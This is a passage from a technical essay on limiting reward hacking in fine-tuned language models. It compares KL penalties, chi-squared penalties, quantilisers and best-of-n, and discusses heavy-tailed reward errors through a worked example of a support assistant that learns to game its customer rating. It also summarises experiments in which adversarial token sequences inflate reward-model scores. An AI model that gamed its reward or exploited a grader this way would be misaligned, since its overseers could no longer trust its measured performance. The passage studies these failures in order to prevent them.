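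For the assistant, which has only three answers, the exact solution is easy to calculate.

| β | Standard | Careful | Games the rating | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.189 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.290 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.03 |
| 1.3 | 0.645 | 0.346 | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.265 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.397 | 0.015 | 0.44 | 0.250 | 0.13 |
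| 0.5 | 0.299 | 0.550 | 0.151 | 1.00 | −0.96 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.196 | 0.775 | 2.52 | −7.56 | 5.06 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.265, near β = 1.3, and falls back to the base policy's 0.189 at β ≈ 0.82, where the policy is only 0.22 nats from the base policy. Any optimisation beyond that point is reward hacking. A policy that always gives the careful answer has a true reward of 1 and is 1.61 nats from the base policy, but no value of β produces it, because the gamed answer is rated higher.

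As 1/β increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy π_β. The correlation of 0.62 under the base policy therefore guarantees only that the first small steps increase expected true reward. The covariance shrinks as the gamed answer becomes more common, and expected true reward peaks when the covariance reaches zero.

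*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for agents that incur a KL penalty for optimising. However little information the designers can convey about the true reward, constraining the agent's capabilities enough ensures that some proxy improves on the starting level. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. The positive result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the designers' own proxy may not be suitable.

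### How likely a rare event can become

Suppose the base policy gives an event probability p and the trained policy gives it probability q. Sorting all outcomes into "event" and "no event" can't increase the divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\ \ge\ q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The two sides can be equal. When the reward is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, Dymetman derives the right-hand side as the exact divergence of the best policy.

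A simpler formula follows from a step in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017). The part q ln q + (1−q) ln(1−q) is never below −ln 2, and the term −(1−q) ln(1−p) is never negative. Dropping the second and replacing the first by its minimum gives

$$q\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)} .$$

For an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted policy, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so the formula limits its probability under the new policy to 12.3% with a budget of 1 nat and 77.4% with 10 nats. Solving the exact inequality numerically lowers these limits to 9.5% and 76%. The next table gives the exact limits for other cases.

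| Probability under the base policy | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

An event's rarity under the base policy gives little protection, because the ceiling on its probability depends only on the logarithm of its base probability. With a budget of 1 nat, making a one-in-a-million event a thousand times rarer lowers its ceiling from 9.5% to 5.9%. Reducing the budget lowers the ceiling much more. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in a thousand requires a budget of about 0.006 nats.

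A policy reaches the ceiling only if it uses the whole budget on that one event. At β = 1 the assistant is 0.13 nats from its base policy and games the rating 1.5% of the time, while the ceiling is 4.6%. Most of the change went into the careful answer, which was already far more common. At β = 0.5 the assistant games the rating 15% of the time, and the ceiling is 22.5%. So as the budget grows, the gaming rate becomes a larger fraction of the ceiling.

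### Which reward errors the penalty insures against

The formula for the best policy also gives a guarantee about true reward. With β = 1 and any function f in place of the reward, the highest possible penalised score is ln Z, which means that for every policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Let R be the true reward and δ = r̃ − R the error, positive where the proxy is too generous. Setting f = δ/β and rearranging,

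$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big].$$

If the exponential average of the error under the base policy, E_{π₀}[e^{δ/β}], is at most 1, the last term can only raise the bound, so the penalised score is a lower bound on the true reward. The designer gives up some proxy reward in exchange for a guarantee that holds for every error that meets this condition.

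Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive the same condition from a game in which an adversary alters the rewards after seeing the policy. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The adversary may make any change that meets the condition in every state. The most damaging change lowers each action's reward by β ln(π/π₀), so the actions whose probability has grown by the largest factor lose the most. The policy's expected reward after this change equals the penalised score.

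For the assistant at β = 1, the adversary would lower the gamed answer's rating by 2.69 and the careful answer's by 0.69, and raise the standard answer's by 0.31. All three would then be worth 0.31, and the assistant would gain nothing by changing its mixture of answers. But the gamed answer's rating is too high by 13, and the penalty allows for an error of only 2.69.

The condition also fails whenever the proxy overstates the base policy's average reward, because the exponential function is convex and the exponential average then exceeds 1. An overstatement for one answer must therefore be offset by an understatement for another. The company's ratings overstate one answer and understate none, so no value of β satisfies the condition. The bound still holds, but its last term is subtracted from the guaranteed reward. At β = 1 this term is 6.1, and the guaranteed true reward is −5.8, while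 the actual value is 0.25. At β = 10 the guarantee is 0.184, just under the base policy's 0.189, and it doesn't exceed 0.189 at any other β. The guarantee therefore can't be used to show the modest improvement that the assistant achieves at any finite β above 0.82.

A larger β covers larger errors, but Brekelmans and colleagues note that a stronger penalty lowers the penalised score, which is the amount guaranteed. In their grid world, an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. With a strong penalty, it can tolerate a large cut in the reward for stepping towards the pill, but it also behaves more randomly near the water.

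### Errors with heavy tails

For some errors the exponential average is infinite at every β, so no price provides any cover. This happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0 .$$

Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

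In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. They show that a KL budget can fail badly when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. For any target, however high, and any positive budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above the target.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of all outcomes above t to c/t for some constant c, and keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Each outcome above t has a reward of at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the expected reward. The divergence is about (c/t) ln(1/P(X>t)), which tends to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

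Suppose the error has the tail P(X>t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises a one-in-a-million event to a probability of 1%. This uses 0.082 nats and adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. With t = 1,000,000, it raises a one-in-a-trillion event to one in 100,000. The gain is again at least 10, but the policy now uses only 0.00015 nats. (In both cases the gain is really about 20, since outcomes above t average 2t.)

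The result carries over to language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. The trained policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes even though the proxy reward rises enormously. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because nothing terrible has to happen.

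If rewards are light-tailed, however, a small budget allows only a small gain. If the reward is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain is σ√(2 KL), or about 0.4σ for 0.082 nats and 1.4σ for 1 nat. Korbak and colleagues mention experiments in which reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL, and say the Bayesian view has yet to explain this. Roughly normal rewards would produce that pattern.

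Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. The factor e^{(V+X)/β} is the product of e^{V/β} and e^{X/β}. Because V and X are independent, favouring high values of the error X raises the proxy score without affecting V, so the policy favours high values of V just as it would if V itself were the reward.

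The difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed error also matters without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimiser that picks at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a light enough tail, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is much heavier than the true reward's, the average returns to its starting level. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse outcome in a similar model. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

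### Would training find such a policy?

Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist within the budget, but training may not find them. An optimiser that learns from its own samples will never sample a one-in-a-trillion outcome unless something leads it there. With a KL penalty, they think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence will both keep growing, so the true reward could grow too. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence, because once the proxy reward is very large, making an occasional hack more extreme raises the average more than improving ordinary answers does, and both use up the same divergence budget.

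The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.00015 nats allows a gain of at most 0.009. The designer has to bound each individual reward, though. If the designer instead applies a bounded function to the average reward, a policy can still push the average very high with almost no divergence. Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped profits leave it with no incentive to avoid huge losses. Bounding the reward also doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. The assistant's rating never exceeds 3, but its true reward still falls to −0.96 at about 1 nat.

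### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The result on Llama's text matters more, since nobody uses random tokens as a base policy.

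Random samples give little evidence about extreme scores, so the paper also searched for high-scoring text directly, changing tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was around e^{−1340}. Producing it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by 0.01 × 1.9048, or about 0.019. (The paper gives 0.02571, which doesn't match its own factors.) With the same divergence, a policy could instead return only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers, which would raise the average reward far more.

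Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tail of the reward is close to a truncated normal distribution across various prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the index describes how scores cluster near the maximum and can't detect an unbounded tail.

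*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues made these measurements without fitting the standard model for extreme values or checking whether their estimates were stable. That model has a shape parameter, which is positive for heavy tails. Near zero, its standard error is about one over the square root of the number of extreme observations, so telling a shape of 0.1 from zero takes at least 400 of them. If only the top 1% of scores count as extreme, that requires at least 40,000 samples. A sample of 16,000 texts also has a 98% chance of missing a one-in-a-million answer, yet a 1-nat budget allows a policy to give that answer almost one time in ten.

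Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially to test their effect on training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores, raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with the sign kept, which preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme scores much larger. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its base, while the training reward generally kept rising. β stayed at 1 as the large rewards grew, so part of the collapse may come from the penalty having become weak relative to the reward. Penalties that weigh large probability ratios more heavily avoided the collapse.

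In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues let a language model pass token sequences directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, an attack known to produce nonsense that scores very highly. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may no longer look light-tailed once an optimiser has found its weak points. Both experiments measured quality with a separate reward model rather than human ratings.

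### Light tails are not enough

Earlier experiments had found that true reward fell as optimisation continued. Light-tailed errors shouldn't cause this if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors aren't independent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a slight dependence between the error and the true reward is enough to limit what optimising the proxy can gain. The true reward V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy, which is V plus the error, is therefore right on average for every value of V. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from the region with errors, so selecting for higher scores never raises the average true reward above 1. (Kwa and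 colleagues give the limit as 0, but a high total favours values of V close to 1.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a general theory without assuming that the error is independent of the true reward.

The largest recent measurement suggests that this kind of dependence is common. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but for most of the reward models the scores of incorrect answers were more spread out, so wrong answers may make up most of the highest scorers.

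Two normal distributions are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose half the base policy's answers are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half are wrong, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}-\frac{3}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

The share of correct answers rises to 54% at β = 3, where the policy is 0.14 nats from the base policy. By β = 1.5 (0.56 nats), it is back to 50%. At β = 0.5 (8.5 nats), only 1.8% of answers are correct, although neither distribution has a heavy tail.

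## Limits on probability ratios: quantilisers, best-of-n and chi-squared

A KL budget of 1 nat allows an event that happens one time in a million under the trusted policy to happen almost one time in ten. A limit on the probability ratio is much stricter. If no answer may become more than five times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, a one-in-a-million answer can rise to at most five in a million, however high its proxy reward.

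### The quantiliser and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent built on such a limit, called a quantiliser, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by expected proxy reward and samples from the best fraction q of them instead of taking the best one. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the top 10%. When q = 1, a quantiliser is the same as the base policy, and as q shrinks, its choice approaches the highest-rated action that the base policy ever takes.

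Several actions may tie at the cut-off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a definition that needs no arbitrary tie-breaking. Let M be the lowest reward level that the base policy exceeds with probability at most q. Then

$$\pi_q(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{q}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\tilde r(x)>M\\ s & \text{if }\tilde r(x)=M\\ 0 & \text{if }\tilde r(x)<M,\end{cases}$$

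where s lies between 0 and 1 and makes the probabilities sum to one. The support assistant's careful and gamed answers have a combined probability of exactly 0.2. A 0.2-quantiliser therefore drops the standard answer and multiplies the other two probabilities by five, so it gives the careful answer 99.5% of the time and games the rating 0.5% of the time.

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(x), the amount by which the proxy overstates its true reward, and that this cost is never negative. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so

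$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_x\pi_q(x)\,c(x)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_x\pi_0(x)\,c(x)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A 0.1-quantiliser has at most ten times the base policy's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly. For the assistant, the rating overstates the gamed answer by 13 and is right about the others, so the base policy's mean hidden cost is 0.013. At q = 0.2 the expected cost is at most five times that, or 0.065. The proxy reward is 1.01, so the true reward is at least 0.945. Here it is exactly 0.945, because the quantiliser makes the only costly answer five times as likely, which is the largest increase possible at this q.

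Of all policies that keep expected cost within 1/q times the base policy's for every non-negative cost function, the quantiliser earns the highest expected proxy reward. One such cost function is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others, so each action's probability can be at most 1/q times its base value. The best policy under these caps fills the highest-rated actions up to their caps until the probabilities sum to one, which is what the quantiliser does.

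Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the matching result for an adversary who chooses the costs. The adversary puts the whole hidden cost on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, so no policy can guarantee more true reward than a quantiliser with the same largest ratio. This also shows why the agent must choose at random. When actions are continuous, such as exact insulin doses, the base policy typically gives each action probability zero. A method that always picks one dose then has an infinite ratio and no guarantee, even if it picks the dose by weighing the proxy reward against similarity to human behaviour.

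### Choosing the fraction

If the base policy's mean hidden cost is at most k, a q-quantiliser guarantees a true reward of at least its proxy reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the proxy reward and k/q, and the designer can choose the q with the best guarantee. For the assistant, the best q is 0.2 when k is between 0.002 and 0.202. If k is larger, the company should use the base policy unchanged. If k is smaller, the best q is 0.001, at which the policy always games the rating.

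Underestimating k can therefore be very harmful. If the company checks 500 answers from the base policy, finds none that games the rating and concludes that k is zero, it will choose a q that earns −10. It should instead use an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 0.6% at 95% confidence after 500 independent checks with no failures. If the rating can overstate an answer by at most 13, then k is at most 0.078. The best choice is still q = 0.2, with a guaranteed true reward of 1.01 − 0.39 = 0.62. But the company needs other evidence for the limit of 13, since a sample without failures gives no information about how bad a failure could be.

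### Three optimisers at the same distance

A chi-squared penalty is a compromise between KL and a strict cap. To find the best policy under it, maximise the proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence. At the optimum, every outcome that keeps some probability has the same marginal value μ, which gives

$$\tilde r(x)-2\beta\,\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tilde r(x)-\mu}{2\beta}\right).$$

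Under a chi-squared penalty, the probability ratio rises linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. *Best-of-Tails* describes the linear reweighting as the more pessimistic strategy.

The three methods can be compared at about 1.6 nats from the base policy, the distance of the 0.2-quantiliser.

- Under a KL penalty with β = 0.44, the three answers have weights 0.8, 0.199e^{1/0.44} = 1.931 and 0.001e^{3/0.44} = 0.914. Dividing by their sum, 3.646, gives probabilities of 0.219, 0.530 and 0.251.
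- Under a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.101, μ is zero and each ratio is the rating divided by 0.202. The standard answer disappears, the careful answer gets 0.199 × 4.95 = 0.985, and the gamed answer gets 0.001 × 14.85 = 0.015.
- The quantiliser multiplies the careful and gamed answers by five, as above.

The true reward is the probability of the careful answer minus ten times that of the gamed one.

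| Method | Games the rating | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.44 | 25% | 251 | 1.62 | 1.28 | −1.98 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.101 | 1.5% | 14.9 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.2 | 0.5% | 5 | 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.945 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 | 1.82 | 1.20 | −0.10 |

The gamed answer's rating is three times the careful answer's, so its probability ratio is also three times as large under the chi-squared penalty. Under the KL penalty, it is 94 times as large. The methods rank in the same order when each uses its best setting: the highest true reward is 0.265 with a KL penalty, 0.84 with a chi-squared penalty and 0.945 with a quantiliser.

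The last row shows that a quantiliser can be unsafe when q is small. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.01 adds only 0.2 nats of KL but makes the gamed answer twenty times as common. The true reward is lower than the base policy's 0.189 when q is below about 0.014.

### Which errors each limit covers

As before, let δ be the proxy reward minus the true reward. For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a guarantee in one line:

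$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\delta]\big)\right]\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(\delta)} .$$

The designer needs only the error's mean and variance under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar argument for proxies that correlate with the true reward. For the assistant, the error has a standard deviation of 0.41 and the chi-squared policy has a divergence of 4.1, so the average error can rise by at most 0.83, and it actually rises by 0.18.

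In the next table, each limit equals the 0.2-quantiliser's distance from the base policy. The table shows which errors each limit covers and how common a one-in-a-million event could become under it.

| Limit | Errors covered | Upper bound on the average error | One-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ≤ 1.61 nats | Bounded exponential average | β KL + β ln E₀[e^{δ/β}] | 15% |
| Chi-squared ≤ 4 | Bounded mean and variance | E₀[δ] + √(χ² Var₀(δ)) | 0.2% |
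| Largest ratio ≤ 5 | Never negative, bounded mean | 5 E₀[δ] | 0.0005% |
| Total variation ≤ 0.8 | Known range | E₀[δ] + 0.8 × range | 80% |

(E₀ and Var₀ are the mean and variance under the base policy.)

The differences matter most for heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues showed that no KL budget limits the average of an error with the tail P(X>t) = 1/t². The mean of this error under the trusted policy is only 2, so a ratio cap of 5 limits its average to 10, and even a policy that always picks from the top fifth of errors averages only about 4.5. The error's variance is infinite, so a chi-squared budget gives no guarantee. If the tail is 1/t³, the variance is 0.75, and a chi-squared budget of 4 limits the increase in the average error to about 1.7.

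### Why total variation fails

Total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of which actions gain it. An optimiser with a total-variation budget therefore takes probability from the actions with the lowest expected proxy reward and gives all of it to those with the highest. Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions that maximise expected proxy reward become more likely, and designers impose a budget because they fear those actions.

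With a budget of only 0.01, the assistant moves one percentage point of probability from the standard answer to the gamed one. The gamed answer becomes eleven times as likely, the careful answer's probability doesn't change, and the true reward falls from 0.189 to 0.089. With a smaller budget the true reward falls less, but no budget above zero improves on the base policy here.

Even if the base policy copied staff who never promise an unapproved refund, a total-variation budget would let the assistant make that promise one time in a hundred. Any finite limit on KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or the probability ratio would forbid it, because the base policy gives that promise probability zero.

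### Best-of-n as an approximate quantiliser

The simplest way to optimise a language model within a ratio cap is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution when no two answers tie. Let F(x) be the probability that a base answer scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws is x with probability

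$$\pi^{(n)}(x)=F(x)^n-F^-(x)^n\ \le\ n\,\big(F(x)-F^-(x)\big)=n\,\pi_0(x).$$

The inequality holds because aⁿ − bⁿ equals (a − b) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1. So best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantiliser with q = 1/n, and hidden costs grow by a factor of at most n.

To find the KL divergence, place each answer at its rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. When single answers are very unlikely, the base policy spreads evenly over the ranks. Best-of-n then has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses as its starting point. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so

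$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers use it as an equality. In their counterexample, the base policy has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no answer has a base probability above p, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)p. This error is negligible for long texts, but the assistant has only a few likely answers, so its best-of-16 policy is 1.45 nats from the base policy, compared with the formula's 1.84.

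Best-of-n achieves almost the highest proxy reward possible at the same KL. Suppose the proxy reward is the rank. Best-of-16 then has a KL of 1.84 nats and averages 0.941, which matches the highest possible average at that KL to three decimal places. A quantiliser with the same KL has q = 0.16 and averages 0.920, but its largest probability ratio is 6.3, compared with 16 for best-of-16. In experiments, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also finds that best-of-n is close to the best attainable trade-off between reward and KL.

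Unlike a KL-penalised policy, best-of-n and the quantiliser use only the order of the ratings. The gamed answer would therefore be no more likely to be chosen if customers rated it 3,000 instead of 3. But it would still rank first whenever it appeared. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this weakness in best-of-n, which is open to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. The paper proposes lowering the scores of answers whose reward estimates are uncertain.

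Under best-of-n, the assistant's true reward is 0.62 at n = 5, peaks at 0.80 at n = 14, and is below the base policy's from n = 77 onwards. At n = 5 the assistant games the rating as rarely as the 0.2-quantiliser does, but a third of the time it has only standard answers to choose from.

Increasing n in best-of-n both draws more samples and optimises the reward harder. A quantiliser can separate these two effects by drawing many answers and picking at random from the top fraction q. With q fixed, extra samples only make the ranking more precise. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) separates them for the chi-squared penalty, using an algorithm that samples from the exact solution of the penalised objective at a fixed β.

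### Hidden benefits and Carey's tests

The quantiliser's guarantee assumes that the proxy never understates an action's worth. Carey allows it to understate by up to some amount b. If k is now the base policy's average overstatement, the guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\tilde r]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,b .$$

The last term covers the case where the base policy's hidden benefits may offset its hidden costs, and the quantiliser may multiply the costs while dropping the benefits. If some answers could be worth 0.1 more than their rating, the assistant's guarantee at q = 0.2 would fall from 0.945 to 0.545.

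Carey proves that if the proxy can both understate and overstate by any amount, only exact imitation of the base policy has a guarantee. If overstatement is limited but understatement is not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantiliser in between. MIRI likewise reports Taylor's finding that quantilisers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

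Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, while the true aim was to finish quickly. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true aim was to stay up and move ahead. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The quantilisers ranked recorded human episodes by proxy reward and learned to imitate the top fraction.

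The quantilisers earned more true reward than an agent trained only on the proxy, which gamed it in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the episodes, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Yet Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the theory gives a guarantee, because the hidden penalty there can never be a benefit.

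The theorem applies to exact sampling from a known base policy, whereas Carey's quantilisers learned imperfectly from a finite set of episodes. One tenth of the 380 pinball games is only 38 games, so worse imitation could easily outweigh the benefit of selecting better games. The tests support quantilisation over unrestricted optimisation, but they give little reason to expect that quantilisers will usually outperform the people they copy.

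### Many decisions in a row

Ratios multiply when a policy makes several choices. A quantiliser that applies q = 0.2 separately to each of ten choices can make a whole sequence 5¹⁰ times as likely, which is nearly ten million. Suppose an insulin pump's base policy gives a slightly high dose one day in five, the proxy rates those doses best, and ten of them in a row would put the patient in danger. The base policy gives ten in a row about once in ten million ten-day periods. The quantiliser gives them in every ten-day period, while staying within its cap each day. For language models, even q = 0.9 at every token allows a ratio of about 38,000 over a 100-token reply.

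Applying q to whole ten-day plans restores the guarantee but gives up much of the gain. If each day's proxy reward is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, sampling from the best fifth every day raises the ten-day total by 14σ, while sampling from the best fifth of whole plans raises it by only 4.4σ.

Designers can do better if they know that hidden costs add up over the states a policy visits. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, studies this case for finite Markov decision processes. A quantilal policy maximises

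$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}[\tilde r(s)]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s)},$$

where μ(s) is the share of discounted time in state s and η is a limit on the base policy's mean hidden cost. The second term is the worst case, in which the whole cost falls on the state whose share of time has grown most. Kosoy proves that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

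This protects the patient when the state includes the glucose level. Dangerously low glucose is rare under the base policy, so a policy that often causes it has a large ratio, even if each of its doses is ordinary. But the designer has to know the transition probabilities, and the limit doesn't cover a harm that depends on a pattern of past actions unless the state records that pattern.

### Is the gain worth the effort?

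*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that a quantiliser adds little to the model it samples from. It becomes more capable only by choosing answers that its base policy rarely gives, which are also the answers people know least about. The post's example is a language model that role-plays a deceptive AI posing as a capable biologist. The gain also takes a lot of computing power, since ten bits of selection require choosing the best of about 1,000 samples, and each further bit doubles that number. The post suggests that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computing power.

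One commenter replies that it is fairer to compare a quantiliser with an agent that optimises without limit. A quantiliser is safer than that agent if the base policy is safe and the task doesn't require heavy filtering. The commenter worries more that the base policy may be unsafe. They also suggest that training a second model on the selected answers could avoid the repeated sampling.

This reply works for tasks that the base policy already does well fairly often. A ratio cap limits rare good actions as much as rare bad ones. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a cure for a disease, a 0.01-quantiliser proposes it at most one time in 10,000. The cap also addresses the objection that an agent satisfied with good results might build an unrestricted maximiser to get them. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will seldom do this if its base policy almost never would.

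How much value the assistant loses under the cap depends on whether the highest rating is right. If the third answer really were worth 3 to the company, the KL-penalised policy at 1.6 nats would yield 1.28, and the 0.2-quantiliser only 1.01.

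## Setting the size of the budget

The right divergence budget depends on how quickly the proxy reward becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the base policy. The designer can't measure this from the proxy reward alone, so they need an independent measure of quality. They also need a way to hold the policy at the chosen distance.

### Penalty, cap or controller

With a fixed penalty coefficient β, the policy moves only as far as the gain in proxy reward justifies. It changes a lot on prompts where much better answers are available and hardly at all elsewhere. But the designer can't tell in advance how far it will move. For the support assistant, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the KL divergence from 1.02 to 5.06 nats.

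A hard cap sets the maximum divergence, but the policy will normally use all of it, even if the last nat adds almost no proxy reward. Some researchers apply a cap only after training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because such runs had tended towards repetitive reward hacking.

A controller adjusts β during training to reach a target KL. The rule used by Ziegler and colleagues is

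$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

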